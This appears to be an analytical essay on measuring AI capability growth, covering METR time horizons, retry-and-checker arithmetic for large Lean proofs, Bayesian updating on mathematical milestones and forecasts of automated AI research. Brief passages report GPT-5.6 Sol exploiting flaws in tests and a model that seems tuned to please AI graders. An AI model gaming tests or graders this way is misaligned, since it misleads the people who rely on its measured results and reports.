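Since every list of problems has its own difficulty, 3% on one list may be more impressive than 90% on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate it:

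1. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed and relies on estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a human, h the horizon and b a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

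According to METR (2026), horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new tasks with checkable answers, they found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

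The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, which roughly agrees with the new figure, given that the tasks have changed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, refers to a full working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. Faisal also reports that most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

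The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too long or too short. Cheating by a model can also distort its horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

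The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

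### Eleven days is not an eleven-day horizon

A horizon on METR's chart measures how long a task would take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the chart is easy to misread, and one mistake is to take the horizon as the time an agent can work without help. The 11 days of the Fermat run are different from both, since they are the elapsed time of a project on which dozens of agents worked in parallel.

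The table lists these measures separately, using the illustrative assumptions that 50 agents worked throughout the run and that an expert would need two hours for each theorem the final proof depends on.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the Fermat run |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Count from start to finish | 264 hours |
| Agent-hours | Add up the time that each agent worked | 13,200 hours |
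| Human-equivalent time | Add up the time that experts would need | About 59,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work |
| Time horizon | Test the model repeatedly on tasks of many lengths | One run can't show it |

Adding agents changes the first two measures in opposite ways. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run lasted 88 hours, but if all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, it would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Even one agent's working time is a poor guide to its horizon. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, successful attempts at a single theorem took up to 95 hours, but an expert might have needed an afternoon or a month to prove the same theorem.

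Human-equivalent time looks more like a horizon, but it is a sum of pieces that may each be short. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. People or agents could easily divide the problems among themselves, so no one would have to keep track of more than an hour's work.

The agents in the Fermat project had to plan the proof and choose its definitions as well as solve separate problems. That is much closer to what METR means by a long task, and success at it suggests that the agents' planning horizon was considerably longer than for a typical lemma. Measuring that horizon would require estimating how long experts need for the same planning, then testing the agents on several such projects to see whether they succeed at least half the time.

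### How a checker turns short pieces into a long project

Suppose a project has 29,511 pieces, as many as the theorems behind the Fermat proof, and an agent has a 50% chance of proving a piece each time it tries. If it tries each piece once and nobody checks the results, the chance that all of them are right is (1/2)²⁹⁵¹¹, a decimal that starts with more than 8,800 zeros.

Now suppose a checker detects every failure and the agent may try each piece up to 20 times. A piece stays unproved only if all 20 attempts fail, which has probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance of completing all 29,511 pieces is then (1 − (1/2)²⁰)²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 97%. With 19 attempts it would be just under 95%.

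The retries are surprisingly cheap. Half of the pieces succeed at the first attempt and a quarter at the second, so the average is two attempts per piece, or about 59,000 in total. The whole project costs only twice as much as a single pass. Even a much weaker agent could finish it with a larger budget:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts to allow per piece for a 95% chance of finishing | Average number of attempts in total |
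|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 59,000 |
| 10% | 126 | 295,000 |
| 1% | 1,320 | 3 million |

An agent with no checker and one attempt per piece would need an error rate of at most about one in 575,000 pieces to have the same 95% chance. An agent with a checker can be much less reliable, so if each piece would take an expert two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon could in principle complete 30 years' worth of human work.

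This calculation assumes that all pieces are equally hard, that attempts are independent and that the plan is correct. Real projects violate all three assumptions.

The calculation assumes that all pieces are equally difficult. Suppose instead that the agent always proves half of the pieces and never proves the other half. Its average success rate is still 50%, but retrying will never complete the project. METR's data fall between these two cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 56 Erdős conjectures that remained unsolved after 172 attempts suggest the same pattern. One piece beyond the model's ability can stop a project, unless the agent finds a way to split it or avoid it.

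**Independence.** An agent that misunderstands a lemma may misunderstand it the same way 20 times, which would make retries less useful than they appear in the table. But attempts can also build on each other: after each rejected proof, Moalla and colleagues' system summarizes what it has proved and learned, then continues from there. On the five Erdős problems, this could be cheaper than starting again.

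A large project needs a correct plan, because no agent can prove a false statement, however often it tries. If each of the 29,511 statements in the plan has a 99.9% chance of being true, about 30 will be false, and the chance that all are true is less than one in a trillion. The project therefore succeeds only if someone notices the false statements and repairs the plan, as the agents did several times in the Fermat run.

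The checker also has to detect every kind of failure, and Lean can't detect a true statement that differs in meaning from the one in the paper. No error message prompts the agent to try again, so these mistakes accumulate, though unevenly. In Bai and colleagues' test, they were concentrated in a few papers, and 13 of the 20 papers had none. Only about seven would have had none if each item had had the same independent 4.3% chance of being unfaithful. Finding one unfaithful statement in a formalization is therefore a reason to check the rest of that paper more closely.

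The retry calculation is a reason to be careful about measuring ability by the size of a finished project. If a lab's agents prove twice as many lemmas, they may have become better at proving each one, or the lab may have paid for more attempts. Proof of a harder lemma that the agents could not prove before, at any budget the lab tried, is stronger evidence of progress.

### Model, harness or budget

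A large run can succeed because of a better model, a better harness or more money, and announced runs often change all three at once. *h1* is unusually helpful because it changes one at a time. In its deliberately simple harness, one model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and keeps going until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. In the table, FC100 is a set of 100 research-level conjectures with known solutions, and PutnamBench has 672 problems from an American undergraduate contest.

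| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol | h1, and 66 problems solved on FC100 | The spending limit per problem fell from $25 to under $9 |
| Harness, from Goedel-Architect, which plans the proof and assigns its lemmas to separate agents, to h1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, and almost the same score on PutnamBench (597 and 598) | The estimated cost per problem fell from $1.47 to $1.08 |
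| Spending limit, from $25 to $150 per problem | h1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The score on FC100 rose from 66 to 73 |

In these experiments, increasing the budget sixfold solved only seven more problems, while changing the model cut the necessary budget by almost two thirds. But the causes also interact, so a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another. In another simple harness, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of PutnamBench. In h1, with equal budgets, Gemini did better because it used the tools more efficiently and rereading earlier text cost it less.

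The harness may matter more on a project with thousands of connected theorems than on a single contest problem. One agent in a loop can't keep track of such a project, as Meta's first attempt at a textbook showed. Moalla and colleagues' results are good evidence that elaborate planning is often unnecessary for one theorem at a time, but they don't show that the Fermat run could have succeeded without its platform.

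Researchers also need a common unit for the budget. Many papers report how many problems a system solves in one attempt, but one attempt by Goedel-Architect may include 16 revisions of its plan, while one by the harness in which Opus did better may include 50 rounds of work. Token counts are better but still misleading. Bai and colleagues gave two models the same 81 proofs to write. Both completed all of them, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6-Terra. DeepSeek's model would still be cheaper if its tokens cost less than 29% as much. Dollars are the most practical unit if a study counts failed attempts and states the prices. Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct their results because Astra's prices weren't yet public and their software had let it spend up to $572 per problem instead of $300. They excluded a solution that had cost $405.

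Nobody is likely to repeat an 11-day run dozens of times, but a smaller experiment could separate the three causes. Researchers could test an older and a newer model on ten new papers that are in neither model's training data, each of which would take an expert several months to formalize. Each model would work on every paper both in a simple loop and on a platform like Prove2Me, with budgets of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per paper. That makes 12 combinations and 120 runs, before any repeats. All runs would start from the same version of Mathlib and the same literature, and experts would check the statements.

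If every run spent its full budget, the total would be $4.4 million. That is much more than an academic group can usually pay, but a lab that spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes could afford it. If the older model finished as many papers as the newer one once it had the platform, most of the improvement would be due to the platform. If both models failed at $10,000 and succeeded at $100,000, the larger budget would be the better explanation. If only the newer model succeeded, in both harnesses and at every budget, the lab would have good evidence that the model itself had improved.

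## How far a milestone should move a forecast

Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasters have to learn from single milestones such as the Fermat proof. How far a milestone should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it was under one view of AI progress than under another. A spectacular result should change a forecast little if everyone expected it, and even a dull result can justify a large change if one view made it very unlikely.

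### A worked example

In April 2026, four months before Claude finished the Fermat proof, Kevin Buzzard told a workshop that he couldn't see a path to formalizing all of it by 2029. AI systems had already formalized the prime number theorem, sphere packing, Meta's textbook and answers to three of the First Proof questions. But Buzzard (2026) pointed out in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the definitions needed for each were already in Mathlib or easy to write. Companies chose such targets because they needed to show that their software worked. Fermat's Last Theorem requires much harder definitions, which he thought AI could not yet write.

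The successes Buzzard listed therefore fit two views about equally well: that AI agents will need people to write difficult definitions for several more years, or that they will soon manage by themselves. Formalizing sphere packing was impressive, but it was likely on both views, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them the way formalizing Fermat could.

Suppose that in April a forecaster gave the fast view a probability of 30% and the slow view 70%. She also thought that AI would formalize Fermat by the end of 2026 with a probability of 40% if the fast view was right, and 5% if the slow view was right. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds of the fast view by the ratio of those two chances:

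3/7 × 40/5 = 24/7

Odds of 24 to 7 are a probability of 77%, so the proof should raise her confidence in the fast view from 30% to 77%. Her forecasts of particular events should move less. If she puts the chance that agents will routinely formalize new number theory papers by 2029 at 90% on the fast view and 20% on the slow view, her overall forecast rises from 41% to 74%.

The answer depends heavily on the 5%. If she had put the chance of the same proof under the slow view at 20%, the ratio would be two instead of eight, and her confidence in the fast view would rise only to 46%. After the event, forecasters can easily feel that they half expected it, so they should write down their estimate of this chance beforehand.

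The table repeats the calculation for three other milestones.

| Milestone | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Ratio | Confidence in the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 40% | 5% | 8 | 30% → 77% |
| Another textbook with simple definitions | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 30% → 34% |
| After Fermat, a theorem that uses much of the same code | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 77% → 84% |
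| One very hard paper, after 100 attempts that the lab doesn't mention | 99% | 39% | 2.5 | 30% → 52% |

Another textbook should barely change her forecast because it was likely under both views. Her forecast should change more if no lab manages one. The chance of that is 5% under the fast view and 20% under the other, so her confidence in the fast view would fall from 30% to about 10%.

The theorem that reuses the Fermat code would have been very surprising in April, but not after the Fermat code existed. A forecaster who forgot this and applied the ratio of eight again would reach 96% instead of 84%.

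In the table, each attempt at the hard paper is assumed to have a 5% chance of success on the fast view and a 0.5% chance on the slow view. If the lab had named one paper in advance and formalized it at the first attempt, the ratio would be ten and her confidence would rise to 81%. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100% on the fast view and 39% on the slow view. With 1,000 hidden attempts, a success is almost certain on both views, so the announcement should barely change her confidence.

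If the lab admits that it succeeded once in 100 attempts, her confidence in the fast view should fall to 4%, because she would expect about five successes if that view were right. The same proof can be evidence for or against rapid progress, depending on how many attempts the lab made.

### Two milestones on the way to Riemann

The results on the Riemann hypothesis are a real case of correlated milestones. The November proof followed two other AI results about the zeta function: an August result from Claude's failed attempt at the hypothesis, and a proof in OpenAI's October release that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before the October proof, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver of the region where zeros might lie, a sliver that keeps narrowing.

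The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving a result as strong as the one from 6 October without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who agreed should have thought a full proof much more likely after that date. Someone who had already revised their forecast in October had less reason to revise it again in November, even though the November result is far more famous.

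A big advantage of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence is that a lab can't pick it afterwards from a long list of things that happened to work. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The number of known attempts is also small. Two by Claude are public, and one of them failed.

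OpenAI's ten solved problems from August are weaker evidence because the number of problems it tried isn't public. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried, which would mean at least 200 attempts. The total is public for the October release. Leech and colleagues report 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI says that 63% of the 372 are complete solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The lower success rate doesn't mean that the model got worse, because the problems may have been much harder.

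### Buzzard's schedule

The schedule of Buzzard's project was never a forecast of when someone would formalize the whole proof, though people often use the project as the human benchmark for the Fermat run. The grant runs until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. The project aims only to reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, which is roughly like formalizing the 150 pages by Wiles and Taylor without the papers they cite. Buzzard set this goal in 2023, when most formalization projects covered a few hundred pages at most and he estimated that the full proof would take thousands.

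The forecasts in his April talk are better ones to compare with the outcome. He was confident that the reduction would be done by 2029 but saw no way to finish the rest by then. He added that "AI optimists" would expect everything within a year, and they were right, almost eight months before the year was up. Extrapolating from the speed of Meta's textbook project, he also joked about spending the grant on a cruise and coming back in 2028, when the available tools would formalize the whole proof in a week. The joke was closer to what happened than his serious forecast, though the year he gave was still too late.

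In 2023 Buzzard doubted autoformalization because he thought it lacked two ingredients. Programmers had written billions of lines of Python but only millions of lines of Lean, and there was no large collection of mathematical sentences paired with Lean translations. By April 2026 both ingredients were still missing, but autoformalization worked anyway, so neither had been necessary.

Buzzard's point about definitions held up better. When he asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, a kind of modular form that his own proof needs, it took three attempts to get something "nearly right". Claude's agents later wrote definitions that were good enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Asher found that some were narrower than those in the literature. Buzzard had also challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem, and Claude proved only the case that Fermat requires. The forecaster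 in the example should therefore become much more confident that agents can finish long proofs in advanced number theory, but only somewhat more confident that they can write definitions other people would want to use.

### Questions on forecasting sites

Forecasting sites give dated probabilities, but what those probabilities mean depends on the exact wording of the question. A clear example is *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* on Manifold, where people bet play money. The answer is yes only if someone merges the proof into Mathlib by 31 December. Buzzard commented there that a finished proof outside Mathlib was "almost certainly what will happen", at least at first. The question's creator admitted that the rule didn't match the title but kept it, to be fair to people who had already bet. The market's 9% in May 2026 was therefore an estimate of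 whether the proof would be merged into Mathlib by the deadline, not of whether anyone would finish it.

The Manifold question *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* requires a public formal proof that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. Wiles and Taylor proved modularity for a large class of these curves, and Claude proved only the part needed for the Frey curve.

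Questions about the Millennium Prize problems add other conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) sets no such condition in its headline question. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review and a prestigious journal. Another Manifold question, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, covers only one company. An older question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025.

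| Event in question | Forecast | What happened | Does it satisfy the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat proof merged into Mathlib in 2026 | 9% (May 2026) | Claude finished a proof in August, outside Mathlib | No |
| Modularity theorem formalized by May 2029 | 74% (October 2025) | Claude proved a restricted version | No, but there is time left |
| AI independently solves a Millennium problem, with journal publication | Median of June 2035 (November 2025) | OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 | Only once a journal publishes it, and people may dispute "independently" |
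| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% (November 2025) | The same | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Riemann hypothesis proved by 2028, with journal publication | No proof 75%, people with AI 20%, AI 3%, people alone 1.7% (February 2026) | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 | Only once a journal publishes it |
| OpenAI first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% (March 2026) | Anthropic was first | No |
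| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Nobody did | No |

The last column alone overstates how well the sceptics did. They did well for July 2025, when the first such solution was still 14 months away, but forecasters expected the events themselves much too late. In November 2025, the median forecasts on related Metaculus questions were September 2031 for the next solution of any Millennium problem and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, five and 33 years too late. Traders in the Manifold market from February 2026 better predicted how the hypothesis would be proved, assigning most of the probability of a proof to people working with AI.

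Many of these numbers come from a few dozen people or fewer, and some were out of date. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 just before it came, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He notes that many forecasters don't update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. The misses are also closer to one large error than to several separate ones, because everyone who underestimated the models of 2026 got several of these questions wrong for the same reason.

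Forecasters can also react too strongly. In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds on a real-money market that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low.

By Bayes' rule, the jump from 5% to 50% was justified only if traders thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026 was 19 times as likely in futures where someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as in other futures. Even if the proof was certain in the first group, its chance in the second would have to be about 5% or less. That may have seemed reasonable to people who had expected a proof in 2035, but not to anyone who had noticed October's results. Other news may have contributed to the jump. Williams (2026),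 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Counting solved problems on a fixed list avoids one weakness of single milestones, because nobody can choose which successes to include. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than were solved in total from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

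Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, not how difficult it is. Old problems, problems in large fields and conjectures that other papers assume in order to prove something else tend to get more mentions. Counting mentions can miss a question that specialists in a small field consider central, or one that has no standard name.

Related problems can also inflate the count, because one proof can remove several entries from a list that contains both a conjecture and its consequences. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function also ruled out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that number theorists had tried to exclude for decades. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a rival list for which language models compared problems by importance, ranks substantial special cases and generalizations separately.

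The number of resolved problems on that list also depends heavily on what "resolved" means. Its October edition classes 238 of the 500 problems as open and another 243 as open with some cases solved. Counting partial solutions as resolved would add those 243 to the total. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI's release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500, which also suggests a sudden jump, though much of that jump comes from the same results that djbinder counted.

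The date a problem's status changes can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 Erdős problems in Thomas Bloom's database changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and people noticed only when the site found a larger audience. A graph of these changes would therefore overstate how many problems were solved in that period.

None of this can plausibly explain a rise from at most four in a year to 32 in half a year. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21%. So AI doesn't seem to be succeeding only on conjectures that a counterexample can settle. A forecaster who thought AI could solve only obscure or unusually easy open problems should give up that view.

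The count is a poor guide to next year's total, though. At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 problems would be gone in 13 months, and the rate would then fall to zero. Tao warned in September that people were using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent more questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing. Tao compares such questions to the seawater around a country that is short of drinking water.

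The rate may also fall long before the list runs out. When a lab first tries a strong model on thousands of problems, it finds the solutions within that model's reach. Trying the same 4,000 problems again with the same model and budget would produce few new solutions. The 32 solutions came partly from a first pass through problems that had accumulated for decades, and the results of the next pass will depend on how much better the next model is.

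### A curve through record line counts

Large Lean projects offer an alternative measure because their line counts have no ceiling, but extrapolating from those counts seems unreliable. Anthropic's Fermat proof was 65 times as long as the sphere packing code from half a year earlier, and Axiom's classification of finite simple groups was more than three times as long as the Fermat proof. From the 25,000 lines of the strong prime number theorem in September 2025 to Axiom's 43.1 million in October 2026, the length doubled about every five weeks. Another year at this rate would produce a proof of around 40 billion lines, some 18,000 times the length of Mathlib.

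The growth rate depends heavily on which points one uses. From sphere packing to Fermat, the length doubled every month. From Fermat to the Riemann proof, it would take about eight months to double. The projects also differ in almost everything that affects their length:

| Project | Lines | Kind of task | Library and starting material | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem, September 2025 | 25,000 | Known proof | Mathlib, a blueprint that people revised, three files from a human project | About three weeks |
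| Sphere packing, early 2026 | 200,000 | Known proofs | Mathlib, a blueprint and 20,000 lines for dimension 8, a paper for dimension 24 | Five days and two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | 13 million | Known proof | Mathlib, a detailed exposition, code from human projects and failed attempts | 11 days, six billion output tokens |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | 43.1 million | Known proof | Mathlib, the Tau Ceti library, about 15,000 pages of literature | 24 days, dozens of agents that staff directed |
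| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 17 million | New proof | Mathlib, an expert's ideas | About six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, budget unknown |

A curve of record lengths would leave out the most important result in the table, the Riemann proof. Williams notes that this proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, but it is less than half as long as Axiom's. A shorter proof of the hypothesis would be a better achievement, yet it would appear even lower on the graph.

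Counting pages of literature instead of lines changes the growth rate again. Meta's textbook has about 500 pages, Buzzard estimated the full proof of Fermat at 2,000 to 3,000, and the classification fills 15,000. Between Meta's project in March and Axiom's in October, the page count doubled about every six weeks and the line count doubled in less than four weeks. Both rates reflect larger budgets as well as better models. The Riemann proof can't be included in the page count because there was no earlier proof to formalize.

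The curve shows that labs can now organize and pay for far larger projects than they could a year ago, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth would remain if the budget stayed the same.

### Which series would make a sound trend

A sound way to measure a trend is to give successive models the same tasks, with the same library, starting material and budget, and to record every failure. METR's time horizons, which double every few months, come closer to this than record-setting results do, although METR has had to add longer tasks as models improved.

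Fixed lists of famous theorems can fail to show progress. When Buzzard (2022) gave the talk *Formalising Fermat*, people had already formalized 98 of the 100 theorems on Wiedijk's list, and reaching 100 took four more years. A graph of the list would be almost flat over the period in which AI learned to formalize mathematics, because nearly all the remaining difficulty was in one theorem.

Benchmarks of open problems leave more room for growth. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes unsolved problems that mathematicians sorted by significance. Epoch AI's earlier announcement, *FrontierMath*, considers how hard people had already tried to solve such problems, which helps separate neglected questions from difficult ones. The commenter at Understanding AI put AI's score at three out of 50, mostly on the less interesting problems. But on 16 September 2026 Epoch AI changed its policy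 on solutions that people and AI find together, so any trend that spans that date should count all solutions under the same rule.

The main difficulty with Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures is that a published solution can enter the next model's training data, so a model released next year might score higher without being better at mathematics. The organizers could remove each conjecture once someone publishes a solution and compare old and new models only on the rest, as long as they can still run the old ones.

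For formalization, the best measure may be the cost of a fixed job. Researchers could choose 20 recent papers, fix the Mathlib version, and record the total cost of formalizing the papers with each new model to a standard experts accept, including failed attempts. If the total fell from $200,000 to $50,000 in six months, the cost would have halved every three months. This measure could still show progress after models complete all 20 papers, and an agent that wrote twice as many lines would score worse if they cost more.

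## Whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in AI research

Even a sound measure of AI's progress in mathematics forecasts only its further progress in mathematics. Many people follow these results because they expect AI to become just as good at AI research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models. Each generation of models could then help build the next, which might greatly speed up progress.

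One argument is that AI improved very fast at mathematics because labs trained models on answers that a computer can check, had them search through many possible solutions, ran large numbers of agents in parallel and built better general models. The argument continues that labs can do all of this in AI research too, so AI should soon improve as fast there. The fast progress in mathematics is hard to dispute now that AI has helped to solve 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months. People disagree about whether the same methods work as well for working out how to build better models.

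### Patel's argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the fullest recent case that progress in mathematics predicts progress in AI research. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He says the speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason he changed his mind.

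Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields, and he agrees that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify. But he argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures is of little use to them unless it leads to new theory. An AI company wants a training recipe that produces a better model, and Patel says that the last decade and a half of deep learning needed little new theory. Working through thousands of well-defined questions would therefore be far more useful to the company than to mathematicians.

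Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already identified its main ingredient, attention. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. On this view, AI research has many easy discoveries left for a system that is persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks current AI is extremely good at both.

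Hindsight makes the example look easier than it was. A system working in 2015 would have had to try many other combinations of known ideas and notice which one mattered. Patel also points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, but OpenAI's agents extended a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on. The Navier–Stokes result is good evidence that AI can finish work that people have prepared. How far this applies to AI research depends on how many half-finished ideas of that quality the AI literature contains, and nobody has counted them.

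Patel also has more direct evidence. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 within a summer. The OpenAI figure measures use rather than results, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as leading. METR's finding is the strongest of the three, and it does not depend on AI's results in mathematics.

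Some people made similar forecasts before the most famous proofs appeared. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He meant that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor.

### Experiments are a worse checker than Lean

Lean's kernel checks a formal proof with little computation and gives a definite answer that is almost never wrong. To find out whether a new training method is better, an AI researcher has to train a model and measure its performance. Someone has to choose the measure, and the result varies from run to run.

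Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, thinks that choosing the measure is most of the work. Researchers have to turn a vague goal into a number that a model can't raise by cheating, and Wu says the essay skips over this. Patel replies in a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that good measures already exist. One is the loss on held-out text, which is how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training. Others are how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity.

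Researchers can compute held-out loss in every experiment, but it doesn't measure whether a model is honest or does what its users want. The general relativity test would be very convincing, but a lab could seldom run it because each attempt requires training a whole model on old texts.

Patel argues more convincingly that real improvements in learning usually show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods then helped in many other areas. A trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise 20 unrelated ones, so a lab that checks many measures can catch most tricks.

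Random variation causes a different problem. If an agent tries 20 useless changes to a training recipe, and chance moves the score by about half a point between runs, the best of the 20 will look like an improvement of about 0.9 points. More attempts with Lean eventually produce a valid proof, but more attempts at a noisy experiment also produce more flukes. Repeating the most promising runs exposes most flukes but takes more computing power.

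Training on automatic grades can also teach a model to produce whatever scores well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's judgement, but it fits Wu's objection, which predicts that such a model will be an excellent researcher when someone has stated the goal exactly and an unreliable one otherwise.

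### Compute, time and Erdil's doubts

Retrying made long formal proofs affordable because each attempt costs little. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeds half the time needed about 59,000 attempts to complete a project the size of the Fermat proof. The same number of AI experiments would cost about $6 million if each ran for 40 hours on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour, or $59 billion if each were a $1 million training run. AI research includes experiments of both sizes, and a method that works in small models may fail in large ones.

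Waiting for experiments also limits how much faster thinking can help. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 40 on thinking and programming and 60 on waiting for results. An AI system that does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast cuts the project to 60.4 days, making it only 1.7 times as fast. If the system also chose experiments well enough to cut the number needed by a factor of 2.3, the project would take 26.5 days, or 3.8 times as fast as the original.

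This is close to the main disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed whether a "software-only singularity" is likely. In this scenario, computing power and the amount of data that doesn't come from AI stay fixed. Better AI uses them more efficiently to produce still better AI, and the loop continues until a decade's progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% over the next three years because he finds the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

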